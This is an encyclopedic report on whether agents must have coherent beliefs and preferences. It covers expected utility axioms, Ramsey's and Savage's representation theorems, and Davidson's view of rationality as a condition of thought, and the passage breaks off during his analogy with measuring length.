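# Must an Agent Be Coherent? Expected Utility, Interpretation and the Conditions of Agency

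## The question and its terms

Whether an agent must be coherent is a question in decision theory, the formal study of how beliefs and desires bear on choice, and in the philosophy of mind and action. An agent here is something whose beliefs and desires explain its behaviour. Its attitudes are coherent when its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and its preferences obey a few structural conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Decision theorists mostly treat incoherence as a failing, much as logicians treat contradiction. Some philosophers, among them Donald Davidson and David Lewis, have made the stronger claim that something's attitudes must meet certain conditions of coherence for it to have beliefs and desires at all, and so to be an agent. This report calls that claim the constitutive thesis. Its opponents reply that people routinely violate those conditions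 and are still agents.

This sense of "agent" is fairly narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception that explains action in terms of intentional action, which is closely tied to acting for a reason. If someone turns on a light and this alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar counts as her action only because she meant to turn on the light. Simple organisms may act in a thinner sense without representing anything, in which case they have no beliefs or preferences that could be coherent or incoherent. The dispute is about things that have, or seem to have, such attitudes.

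### An umbrella, in words and in numbers

A woman looks out of the window and takes her umbrella because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. Her belief and desire explain what she does only because they fit together with the act. If she wanted to get wet, the same belief would be a reason to leave the umbrella at home. If she thought the umbrella was full of holes, her wish to stay dry would not explain why she takes it.

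Onlookers rely on the same fit when they infer someone's attitudes from what they do. Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?*, gives the case of Tim, who intends to drink a beer and heads for the fridge. An onlooker concludes that Tim believes there is beer in the fridge, because walking there would make no sense if he believed the only beer was in the garage. The onlooker assumes only that Tim's attitudes fit one another and what he does, not that he is acting wisely or has good evidence. Tim may have a better place to be, such as a child support hearing (Worsnip's example), and his belief may rest on a hazy memory.

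In decision theory, a credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, and a utility is a number for how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the outcome will occur. The figures below come from the umbrella case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, where the credence in rain is 0.6.

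| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Taking the umbrella comes out ahead, so a woman with these attitudes who takes it does what she expects to satisfy her preferences best.

The utilities must do more than rank the outcomes. Suppose they are instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The verdict changes because the middling outcome now lies only a third of the way from the worst to the best, whereas on the original scale it lay halfway. Leaving the umbrella is in effect a gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and a 0.6 chance of the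 worst, which is better than an outcome a third of the way up but worse than one halfway up. Doubling every utility and adding 7 would not change the verdict, because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary.

### The laws and the axioms

The probability laws place three requirements on credences. No credence can be below 0. Anything certain must have credence 1, so someone who is only 0.9 sure that it will either rain or not rain breaks the laws. If two things cannot both happen, the credence that one or the other will happen must be the sum of the credences in each. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain also breaks the laws, because the two should add up to 1 but add up to 1.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) also states the laws in a comparative form, for people who think in terms of more and less likely. For example, if you think Red is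 more likely than Blue to win a race, you should think "Red or Green" is more likely than "Blue or Green".

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used four axioms about preference. These apply to lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with given probabilities.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes a lifelong resident of Germany who has never considered whether she would rather live in Nebraska or Wyoming. She has no preference between them, which is different from being indifferent. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between caring for his sick mother and joining the French Resistance, may also lack a preference, even though he has thought about the choice at length. Many philosophers therefore doubt that rationality requires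 completeness, and ask only that the agent could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other axioms.

*Transitivity* requires that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Worsnip gives the example of a philosopher whose preferences for his Saturday form a cycle. He would rather work on his article than volunteer at a homeless shelter, because the article matters and he can write it in his pyjamas. He would rather volunteer than watch television, because choosing television over the shelter seems callous. But he would rather watch television than work on the article, because he is tired.

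*Independence* is the requirement that if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B in a lottery makes the lottery no worse, whatever else it might pay. The best-known violation comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Somebody draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the options pay as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
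| Option 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Option 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Option 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer option 2 to option 1, because option 2 is certain to pay, and prefer option 3 to option 4, because they may well win nothing with either. Yet within each pair the last column is the same for both options, and without that column the two pairs are identical. So no assignment of utilities to the sums of money allows both preferences to maximise expected utility.

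*Continuity* requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, she is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C. A person violates it if she would refuse any chance of gaining $10 that carried a risk of death, however small. Many people say they would refuse, though they would probably accept a small risk of death by crossing a road to pick up a $10 note.

Defenders of these conditions often argue from exploitation, using Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss to someone whose credences break the probability laws) and money pumps (series of trades that do the same to someone with circular preferences). Representation theorems matter more for the constitutive thesis. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, fully determined apart from its zero and unit, on which she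 always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Leonard Savage proved a stronger result in 1954. He started from preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, with no probabilities supplied. From a longer list of axioms, he derived the utilities and a single set of credences that obeys the probability laws.

The theorems establish that such an agent *can be described* as maximising expected utility. They do not establish that the numbers in the description are her beliefs and desires, and Thoma points out that they leave room for other descriptions of the same preferences. Whether an agent can fail to maximise her utilities depends on what a utility is. If it measures something real in her, such as strength of desire, she can have utilities and fail to maximise them. If it is only a convenient summary of her preferences, a person who breaks the axioms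 has no utilities to maximise. The second reading makes one version of the constitutive thesis true by definition, but rather trivially so, since a person for whom no utility function exists might still want things.

### "Ought to be coherent" and "must be, to be an agent"

Suppose the woman has the credences and utilities in the first table but leaves the umbrella at home. We could say that she made a mistake, or that the table must be wrong about her, because a person who acts like that does not have those attitudes. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes two uses of the theory along these lines. In its normative use, the theory describes how people ought to choose, and anyone may fall short. In its interpretive use, we use it to find out what people believe and want, which works only if we assume that they more or less conform to it.

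The two uses are in tension. If an interpreter can make sense only of people who maximise expected utility, then anyone who does not is unintelligible. But people do seem to violate the theory, and they are still intelligible. If they never violated it, there would be little point in telling them to follow it.

Philosophers describe this contrast as one between regulative and constitutive rules. Regulative rules govern something that would exist without them. People ate before there were table manners, and a person who chews with his mouth open is still eating. Constitutive rules, John Searle writes in *Constitutive Rules*, "constitute the phenomena they regulate". Chess is the stock example. Without its rules there would be pieces of wood on a squared board, but no castling or checkmate. Searle made the distinction famous in the 1960s, but Giuseppe Lorini and Wojciech Żełaniec, introducing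 a special issue of Argumenta (2018), trace it to the Polish legal philosopher Czesław Znamierowski, who used chess to illustrate it in 1924.

A chess player who gives away her queen is playing badly, but one who keeps moving her bishops along the ranks is not playing chess. Proponents of the constitutive thesis think incoherence is like the second case, a failure to be an agent at all. Their opponents think it is like the first, a way of being an agent badly. There are also cases in between, since one illegal move that nobody notices hardly shows that there was no game.

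Someone may also follow the rules of a game without playing it. Argumenta's editors retell Hubert Schwyzer's story about a country where a priest enacts chess once a year to learn the will of the gods. He keeps every rule, and if white mates black the crops will flourish, but nobody wins or loses, and it is at least doubtful that he is playing a game. A defender of the constitutive thesis can accept the parallel, because the thesis is that an agent needs coherence, and an agent may need other things too.

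### Four positions

The philosopher with the circular Saturday is a useful test, because the answers to the title question differ over what is true of him.

On the strict version of the constitutive thesis, an agent's attitudes are coherent without exception, so the philosopher cannot have the three preferences as described. Defenders of this version usually redescribe the options. Buchak discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, home to Rome because Rome bores him, and mountaineering to home because he does not want to be a coward. To Maurice, staying home when he could have gone to Rome is different from staying home when he could have climbed. If these count as two options, his preferences are no longer circular. The same move works for the philosopher, since what he minds is watching television *instead of volunteering*.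 But if an interpreter may split options as finely as she likes, no pattern of choice counts as incoherent, and the strict version becomes trivially true. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only where it would be rational to prefer one to the other. With a limit of that sort, some patterns of choice do count as incoherent, and agents who show them are counterexamples to the thesis.

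The approximate version requires only that an agent's preferences come close enough to satisfying the axioms. In Buchak's own proposal, the interpreter takes the agent's actual preferences, finds the nearest set that satisfies the axioms, and infers the agent's beliefs and desires from that set. Her example is a person who generally carries an umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50 per cent chance of rain, but who once leaves it at home when rain is almost certain. His habit shows how much he minds carrying the umbrella compared with getting wet, and the exception counts as a mistake. Buchak holds that the inferred attitudes are still his because to act is to *aim* at taking the means to one's ends, and people can fail at what they aim to do. If the philosopher's other preferences are coherent, he too is an agent who has made a mistake. Only someone whose preferences are not close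 to any coherent set fails to act intentionally. Buchak concedes that the method has difficulty with anyone whose beliefs or desires are inconsistent, since it always attributes a consistent set. It also needs a measure of nearness, and she mentions several: the fewest changes, the values the agent would endorse when clear-headed, or the best match with the rest of the agent's psychology.

Worsnip counts a set of attitudes as incoherent when it is part of their nature that anyone who holds them all is disposed to give one up under "full transparency", that is, when she knows and consciously believes that she has them all. The philosopher can really have his circular preferences as long as he thinks about the options two at a time. If he announced all three together and felt no pressure to change any, he would sound as if he were joking, and Worsnip would conclude that he had only desires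 that each favour an option in one respect, not all-things-considered preferences. The account allows any amount of incoherence that the agent doesn't notice. It may also include fewer requirements than decision theorists want, because Worsnip leaves open whether the probability laws are requirements of coherence in his sense. Fink (2022), in *What (in)coherence is not*, objects that the definition cannot assess every combination of attitudes, and that it makes an agent incoherent merely for having a single attitude.

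On the idealisation view, the philosopher has three preferences that form a circle and is still an agent. Coherence either describes a perfect reasoner, whom he may have reason to imitate, or is a simplification that makes models of choice tractable. For this reason, psychologists and economists who study actual choices have largely dropped expected utility and build models that include the deviations from it.

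Doubt about whether expected utility theory is the right norm of rationality affects all four positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to the claim that the theory captures all rational preference: infinite value, goods that may not be comparable, credences too vague to express as a single number, and aversion to risk. If Allais's subjects are not irrational to violate the independence axiom, then obeying it can hardly be a condition of being an agent. Buchak holds that maximising expected utility is one of several norms a rational agent may adopt, and that if action aims at some other norm, interpreters will have to use that one instead.

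## Ramsey and Savage on reading beliefs and desires from choices, 1926–1954

Frank Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, when he was a mathematics lecturer at Cambridge. It was published in 1931, a year after he died at 26. He wanted to know what it could mean to believe something to a degree of, say, two thirds. The economist John Maynard Keynes had given one answer in 1921. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), Keynes took probability to be a rational degree of belief in a proposition, where "rational" did not depend on anyone's preferences. Keynes thought this degree rested on a logical relation between the proposition and the evidence for it, and that people could perceive such relations. Ramsey answered that he did not perceive them and suspected that other people didn't either. Patrick Suppes, in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* (2006), remarks that this is a psychological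 argument, and Ramsey's own theory begins with psychology too.

### Belief as a basis of action

Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is the extent to which someone is prepared to act on it. He thought the view that it is the strength of a feeling was plainly false, because nobody feels strongly about things they take for granted.

Ramsey's example is a traveller at a crossroads who sets off along the road he thinks is probably right, then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The more confident he is, the less far he will go out of his way to ask. Suppose that reaching the right place is worth 10 to him, reaching the wrong one is worth 0, and the longest detour he would accept reduces the value of his journey by 3. Asking is then worth 10 − 3 = 7, since it puts him on the right road for certain. At that distance he is indifferent between asking and walking on, so walking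 on must also be worth 7, and his credence that he is on the right road must be 0.7.

The example assumes that we already know what the outcomes are worth to him. The traditional solution was to offer bets for money and look for the worst odds a person would accept. Ramsey thought this method sound in principle but inexact. An extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, some people enjoy gambling and others dislike it, and the offer of a bet may change what someone thinks. He therefore had to build a scale of value that did not rely on money before he could measure anyone's beliefs.

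### From a fifty-fifty gamble to a credence of 0.7

Ramsey starts with a proposition that the person does not care about in itself, such as "this coin will land heads". He calls it *ethically neutral*, which means that she always values two possible worlds equally if they differ only in whether it is true. Without this condition, her choices would reflect both how likely she thinks the proposition is and how much she wants it to be true.

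Ramsey then looks for an ethically neutral proposition that the agent believes to degree one half. Suppose she prefers a concert to an evening at home and is offered two gambles. The first gives her the concert if a coin lands heads and the evening at home if it lands tails, and the second swaps the prizes. If she thought heads more likely than tails, she would prefer the first gamble. If she is indifferent between the gambles, Ramsey defines her credence in heads as one half.

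With this coin he can compare differences in value. For any outcomes A, B, C and D, he defines the step from B up to A as equal to the step from D up to C when she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails". The definition makes sense because ½A + ½D = ½B + ½C exactly when A − B = C − D. We can assign 0 to the evening at home and 10 to the concert. An outcome she likes exactly as much as a coin toss between the two is then worth 5, and one she likes as much as a toss between that outcome and the concert is worth 7.5. By dividing intervals this way, we can place any outcome as precisely as we like, provided there are enough outcomes to fill the gaps.

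Suppose that dinner with a friend comes out at 7. We can now measure her credence in any proposition p, for instance that it will rain tomorrow. She turns out to be indifferent between having the dinner for certain and a gamble that gives her the concert if p is true and the evening at home if it is false. Ramsey defines her credence in p as the difference between the sure outcome and the worse prize, divided by the difference between the two prizes:

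(7 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.7

If we double every value and add 7, as in the umbrella case, the ratio is (21 − 7) / (27 − 7), which is still 0.7. But the definition works only if other outcomes give the same ratio. If a different dinner and a different concert gave 0.4, no single number would be her credence in p. Ramsey therefore adds axioms to ensure that the ratios agree, including a requirement that her indifference be transitive.

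### How much of this Ramsey believed

The method assumes that people do what they think most likely to get them what they want. Ramsey knew that psychologists had abandoned this theory and said that it could not fit all the facts, but he thought it a useful approximation, especially in people's working lives and when they act self-consciously. He compared this "artificial system of psychology" with Newtonian mechanics, which people still use profitably even though they know it is false.

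Ramsey was equally relaxed about the mathematics. He gave axioms but no full proof, because he thought that doing more would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, accordingly calls the theorem "somewhat incomplete" and reads the axioms as the conditions under which the measurement process applies. On this reading, someone who violates the axioms can still have beliefs and desires that the process cannot measure, just as an object too hot for a thermometer still has a temperature.

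"Truth and Probability" gives little support to the claim that people must maximise expected utility to have beliefs. Ramsey thought people roughly do so in many cases, and he used this approximation to define a numerical measure of belief.

### The laws of probability as laws of consistency

Ramsey derived the laws of probability from his definitions and concluded that they are laws of consistency, which extend formal logic to partial belief. Logic rules out believing certain propositions together, but does not determine which propositions to believe. Similarly, the probability laws only constrain which credences a person may combine, and do not single out 0.7 as the right credence in rain.

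Ramsey said that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone who broke these laws, so that the person would lose whatever happened. Suppose a woman has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. A ticket that pays 10 if it rains is worth 6 to her, and so is a ticket that pays 10 if it doesn't. (The sums are in units of utility, so the declining value of money does not matter.) If the bettor sells her both tickets at 6 each, she pays 12 and gets back 10 whether or not it rains.

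| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought for 6 | +4 | −6 |
| Ticket on no rain, bought for 6 | −6 | +4 |
| Both together | −2 | −2 |

If her credences were both 0.4, the bettor would buy the tickets *from* her at 4 each, paying 8 and collecting 10. Ramsey stated the general result without proving it, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved it in the 1930s.

The argument assumes that she will still pay 6 for the second ticket once she holds the first, and that someone is there to bet with her. Ramsey relied little on either assumption. He thought it absurd that her choices would depend on how the options were presented to her. The two tickets together guarantee 10. She pays 12 for this guarantee when it is split into two tickets, though she would presumably pay no more than 10 for it whole. The sure loss is a clear symptom of her valuing the same thing in two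 ways.

Ramsey distinguished two grades of consistency, which bear on whether an agent's incoherence is a fault or an obstacle to measuring her credences. The lower grade is having a definite credence in a proposition at all, which requires being willing to bet on it at the same odds whatever the stakes. The higher grade is obeying the probability laws, which also requires keeping her odds on different propositions in line with one another. An agent who lacks the lower grade has no definite credence to measure, while one who lacks only the higher grade has definite credences that are inconsistent, which sounds like a fault.

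However, his own definition blurs the distinction because, as *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out, it presupposes that a person's credences in p and not-p add up to 1. A gamble that pays 10 if p and 0 otherwise is the same gamble as one that pays 0 if not-p and 10 otherwise. In the worked case, applying the ratio to not-p gives (7 − 10) / (0 − 10) = 0.3, so the two credences add up to 1 automatically. The method could never yield 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. For the woman with the two tickets, it would instead give a credence in rain of 0.6 from one ticket and 0.4 from the other. By Ramsey's definition she then has no definite credence in rain, and the inconsistency that the Dutch book was supposed to expose becomes a failure of measurement.

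Ramsey said that a person with inconsistent beliefs would make absurd choices and that others could exploit her. He was criticising her for managing her beliefs badly, not denying that she had any. Near the end of the paper he also held that the logic that tells people how to think can conflict with formal logic, which would be an odd thing to say if consistency were necessary for having thoughts at all.

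By 1929, Ramsey had moved closer to the view Savage would later take. In a short postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility, rather than as a psychological quantity.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: utility from given probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had an easier task than Ramsey because they took the probabilities as given. Let the concert again be worth 10 and the evening at home 0. If someone is indifferent between the dinner and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the concert and a 30 per cent chance of the evening at home, the dinner is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Ramsey used the same equation to find a credence from known utilities.

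Buchak explains why economists and philosophers welcomed the result. People cannot easily identify their precise utilities by introspection, so advice to maximise their own expected utility would be hard to follow. With the theorem, we can instead work out a person's utilities from her choices between pairs of lotteries and check whether she is maximising. But we cannot use it to find out what she believes, because it starts from probabilities that everyone accepts.

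### Savage's acts, states and consequences

Leonard Savage, a statistician at the University of Chicago, wanted a theory for people who have no such probabilities to go on. He introduces the set-up in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) with the example of an omelette. Your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you have to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

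| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

The columns are *states* of the world and the cells are *consequences*. An *act* is a whole row, a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Savage's axioms restrict the person's preferences among acts.

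Savage's first axiom combines completeness and transitivity. His second expresses what he called the *sure-thing principle*. In his example, a businessman is deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys it without waiting for the result. Under the axiom, when two acts have the same consequences in some states, the choice between them should not depend on what those consequences are. The axiom plays the same role for acts as the independence axiom does for lotteries.

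Savage's third axiom requires that learning the state of the world not change how good a consequence is. Savage considers a man who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket for a picnic. The man prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if he learned that there was no water nearby. Savage replies that consequences, in his sense, are things like having a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach "twiddling a brand-new tennis racket" while they swim, rather than owning a bathing suit. He protects the axiom by redescribing the options, as Broome did with Maurice's travels, which raises the same worry about how much redescription to allow.

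The fourth axiom connects preference with belief. A man has taken two eggs, one brown and one white, out of his icebox. We offer him a dollar if he picks one and it proves good, and promise to replace both eggs with good ones in any case. If he picks the brown egg, Savage says that it is more probably good *to him*. The promise of replacements ensures that he has no other reason to care which egg is good, much as Ramsey's ethical neutrality does. The axiom requires him to make the same choice for any other prize. Savage admits that a man might choose differently for a penny than for a dollar, because he would not think much about a penny, and proposes to pretend that thinking takes no effort.

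So far the man's preferences only rank events as more or less probable. The fifth axiom simply requires that he prefer some consequence to another. The sixth makes numerical probabilities possible by requiring that he could divide the world into pieces so small that changing an act's consequence in any one of them would not reverse a definite preference. He could do this with a long enough series of coin tosses, even if the coin were not fair.

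Savage then measures an event's probability by comparing the event with a collection of small pieces. Suppose we divide the world into 1,000 pieces that are almost equally probable, and the person ranks rain as at least as probable as 700 of them together but not as 701. His proof shows that the probability of rain must lie between 0.699 and 0.702. Finer divisions narrow the interval, and in the limit only one number remains. Once events have probabilities, acts can be treated as lotteries, and utilities follow much as they did for von Neumann and Morgenstern. A seventh axiom covers acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

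Savage's seven axioms yield the single set of credences and the utilities described earlier. Ramsey had assumed an ethically neutral proposition believed to degree one half, whereas Savage derives the numbers from more general conditions on preference. But the credences are unique only among descriptions that calculate expected utility as he does, and later writers constructed rival descriptions of the same preferences. Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, assigns both credence and utility to propositions and allows a wider range of each to fit the same preferences.

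### "To police my own decisions"

Savage says that his axioms can be read as predictions about how people or animals behave, or as criteria of consistency that resemble logic. He calls the predictive theory "crude and shallow", though useful within limits. He was interested in the second reading, and his main use for the axioms was "to police my own decisions for consistency".

We predict that people will believe the logical consequences of what they believe, and we are often right. But if they always did so, nobody who accepted the axioms of mathematics would have to study it, since they could give the ten-thousandth decimal of π on demand. Savage's ideal person could do this. Savage's theory also treats a plan for all contingencies as a single decision, though he concedes that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan even a picnic in this way.

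Savage imagined someone telling him that she broke his axioms because she would rather follow her taste than his theory. He saw no way to refute her and could only describe his own experience. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt uncomfortable, as he did on finding a contradiction in his beliefs, and could easily reverse one of the preferences. He added that at least one of the three "is not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". The first half of that remark suggests that one of the three never was a preference, so he had only seemed incoherent, while the second half suggests that he had been incoherent and then stopped. Worsnip's account of incoherence, on which people rarely keep such attitudes once they consider them together, fits the second reading better.

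Savage's best-known correction concerns Allais's choices. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) recalls his confrontation with Allais over the sure-thing principle at a colloquium in Paris in 1952. Savage acknowledged that introspection about such cases seems to count against the principle, and his own first preferences violated it. After working through the choices again, he reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original answer. This is good evidence about Savage, but it will not persuade someone who works through the same choices and keeps her preferences.

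The axioms do not determine which attitude to correct, either. Savage describes a person who thinks that all 32 possible results of five coin tosses are equally probable, and also that four or five heads in five tosses is more probable than heads on both of the first two. These opinions conflict, because 6 of the 32 results contain four or five heads, while 8 begin with two heads. Most people, Savage included, would keep the equal probabilities and drop the other opinion. His reason was that we give up opinions we feel unsure of for those we feel sure of, but he knew of no way to make the notion of feeling sure precise. His example assumes that someone can hold both opinions, and one more firmly than the other, before any coherent set of credences describes him.

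### Defining, measuring or regulating

Ramsey and Savage each use the axioms in three ways, and neither settles how they fit together. Ramsey *defines* a credence as a ratio, treats the ratio as a way of *measuring* belief, and calls people who break the resulting laws *inconsistent*. Savage also defines probability, and says we should judge his definition by what it contributes to the theory of decision, not by how well it captures ordinary usage. He objects to asking people which event they think more probable, because he considers a state of mind that never shows in behaviour irrelevant. But he is content for someone using the theory to guide his own decisions to ask himself what he *would* do.

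If the axioms define credence, the woman who buys both tickets has no credence in rain that could violate the probability laws. If they only state when a measuring procedure works, she may well have one, but these bets will not reveal it. If they regulate credences, she must already have some and ought to change them. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, weakens even the claim that the axioms regulate credences. He holds that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, comparing a person's problem with a gambler's in a game of pure chance. On his view, the analogy may or may not be cogent, and other arguments are sometimes better.

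According to Buchak, theorists widely agree that the probabilities are supposed to represent an agent's beliefs, but still disagree about whether preferences define the probabilities or only help us discover them. Those who define utility by preferences can also regard it as real. Functionalists, for example, hold that a desire is a real psychological state partly constituted by its role in producing preferences. If they are right, someone whose preferences do not even roughly fit any utilities may lack the desires themselves, rather than have desires that we cannot measure.

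## Davidson on rationality as a condition of thought, 1955–1985

Donald Davidson worked on decision theory before he published the papers on mind and action that made his name, and he ran experiments on it for several years. He joined the philosophy department at Stanford in January 1951, a few months after Patrick Suppes, and the two began working on the theory of value with their colleague J. C. C. McKinsey, a logician. In *Memories of Donald Davidson*, Suppes (2006) recalls that neither he nor Davidson had run an experiment before. Suppes tended to assume that this work influenced Davidson's later ideas about belief, desire and meaning, although they never discussed it in depth. Davidson's papers make the assumption plausible. He first treated transitivity as a standard of rational choice, then tried to test whether people meet it, and finally argued that nothing could have preferences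 without largely meeting it.

### Mr. S. and the department head

In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) wanted to state formal conditions that any rational pattern of choice must meet, as logic does for belief. They called a ranking of options rational if it is complete and if preference and indifference are both transitive. They required completeness only within a chosen set of options, so a rational person did not have to rank every pair of things, such as the Venus de Milo and *Don Giovanni*.

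Their test case for transitivity is Mr. S., whose department head offers him three posts. He can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate because the prestige is worth more to him than $500, and associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank. Each preference looks sensible by itself.

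Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes objected that cyclic preferences like Mr. S.'s cannot guide a choice. They held that a choice is rational only if the chooser prefers no other available option, and whichever post Mr. S. takes, he prefers another. To make the point obvious, they added the first published money pump, an idea they credited to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Mr. S. prefers the associate post to the assistant one, so the department head lets him have it for $25. For another $25, he becomes a full professor. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, so the head offers him that too. If he pays a third time, he has the post he started with and $75 less.

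Later writers have built money pumps against violations of the other axioms, but they disagree about what the one against Mr. S. contributes. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, agrees with Johan Gustafsson that it only illustrates an irrationality that would be there even if nobody exploited Mr. S. Gustafsson had concluded that the series of trades was unnecessary, because the head could offer all three posts at once and Mr. S. would have to take one even though he preferred another. Piper replies that a single choice among the three would only show which post he liked best. If choices determine preferences, as this reply assumes, only a series of choices can contain a cycle.

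In 1955, Davidson and his co-authors thought that Mr. S. really had the three preferences and that they were irrational, but did not suggest that he was any less of an agent. They insisted that one must decide what counts as evidence of a preference before asking whether his ranking is rational. An economist might look at how long he would work for each option, while a psychologist might accept what he says he prefers.

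### The Stanford experiments

At Harvard in 1948–49, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee tried to measure the utility of money by offering students and National Guardsmen gambles on poker dice. They told their subjects the odds and assumed that the subjects' credences matched them. Moscati explains in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that the psychologist Ward Edwards then found that bettors' credences differ from the mathematical probabilities. This was a serious problem because an experimenter who knows neither the credences nor the utilities cannot infer either from a choice between gambles.

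In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, Davidson, Siegel and Suppes tried to measure utility and subjective probability separately, using a theory close to Ramsey's. Davidson and Suppes, both philosophers, had recruited Sidney Siegel, a psychologist finishing his doctorate at Stanford, because he knew how to run experiments. In spring 1954 they hired nineteen male students through the university's employment service and had them choose between gambles for small amounts of real money. They concluded that utility can be measured and that the results supported expected utility theory, though they limited the claim to "some individuals" in suitable conditions.

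A second experiment, early in 1955, went less well. Davidson and Suppes, who reported it in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model* (1956), wanted to measure the utility of things other than money and use the results to predict further choices. Seven music students chose between gambles with classical LP records as prizes, but they made so many intransitive choices that it was hard even to rank the records. Moscati thinks most of the students probably found the records too similar. If so, these cycles are weak evidence about their preferences. Someone who tossed a coin to choose within each pair of three options would produce a cycle one time in four, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular.

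By 1958, Davidson had begun to treat variation in people's choices as normal. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak 1958) starts from the observation that people offered the same options twice do not always choose the same one, even when nothing relevant seems to have changed. Standard theories of choice did not allow for this.

### Cycles that faded

Another experiment, with Merrill Carlsmith, ended Davidson's career as a psychologist. He describes it in "Psychology as Philosophy", a 1971 lecture included in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). Subjects chose between every pair in a small set of options, then faced the same pairs again in later sessions. The options were too complicated for them to remember their earlier choices, and the experimenters paid out only at the end so that nobody learned from the results. In the early sessions,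 some subjects made cyclic choices, such as picking A over B, B over C and C over A. The cycles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions every subject was almost perfectly consistent.

The other finding completely surprised him. When he pooled each person's choices over all the sessions and took the option chosen more often in each pair as the real preference, he found almost no cycles. For example, suppose a woman always picks A over B and B over C, and picks A over C in five sessions out of six. In the other session she picks C over A, which creates a cycle, but her pooled choices still rank A above B and B above C.

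Davidson inferred that people had consistent values from the start and got better at acting on them, but the pooled choices do not establish this. If people had no settled preferences at first but settled on a ranking by the third session, the last four sessions would outweigh the first two and the totals would still be consistent. Davidson also does not report how many subjects he had or how often their choices were cyclical.

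Davidson doubted that such experiments test the theory, for two reasons. First, a theory like Ramsey's describes an agent's dispositions to choose at one moment, so it predicts nothing about her later choices unless her beliefs and values stay the same. In these experiments, the act of choosing had changed people's later choices. Second, the results were very easy to interpret as consistent. If cyclical choices become less common without any teaching, we tend to regard them as mistakes, and if someone usually chooses A over B, we say she prefers A. An experimenter who can dismiss every inconsistent choice in this way is not testing transitivity.

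Davidson did not blame the experimenters for this. To measure a person's credences by Ramsey's method, an experimenter must find an event for which she is indifferent to which of two prizes goes with which result, whatever the prizes are. Saying that she has a credence of 0.7 in rain therefore assumes that her choices in general fit the theory. Davidson concluded that anyone who describes people's behavior as choice must find a good deal of consistency in it.

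### The analogy with length

Davidson thought that physicists make a similar assumption when they measure length. Let L(x, y) mean that x is longer than y. Length then obeys this law:

L(x, y) and L(y, z) → L(x, z)

If rod A were longer than B, B longer than C and C longer than A, no numbers could record their lengths, because A's would have to be greater than itself. But the same law holds for "heavier than" and "warmer than", so we also need a test that is specific to length. Let O(x, y) be an observation, for instance that x sticks out past y when we lay them side by side:

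O(x, y) → L(x, y)

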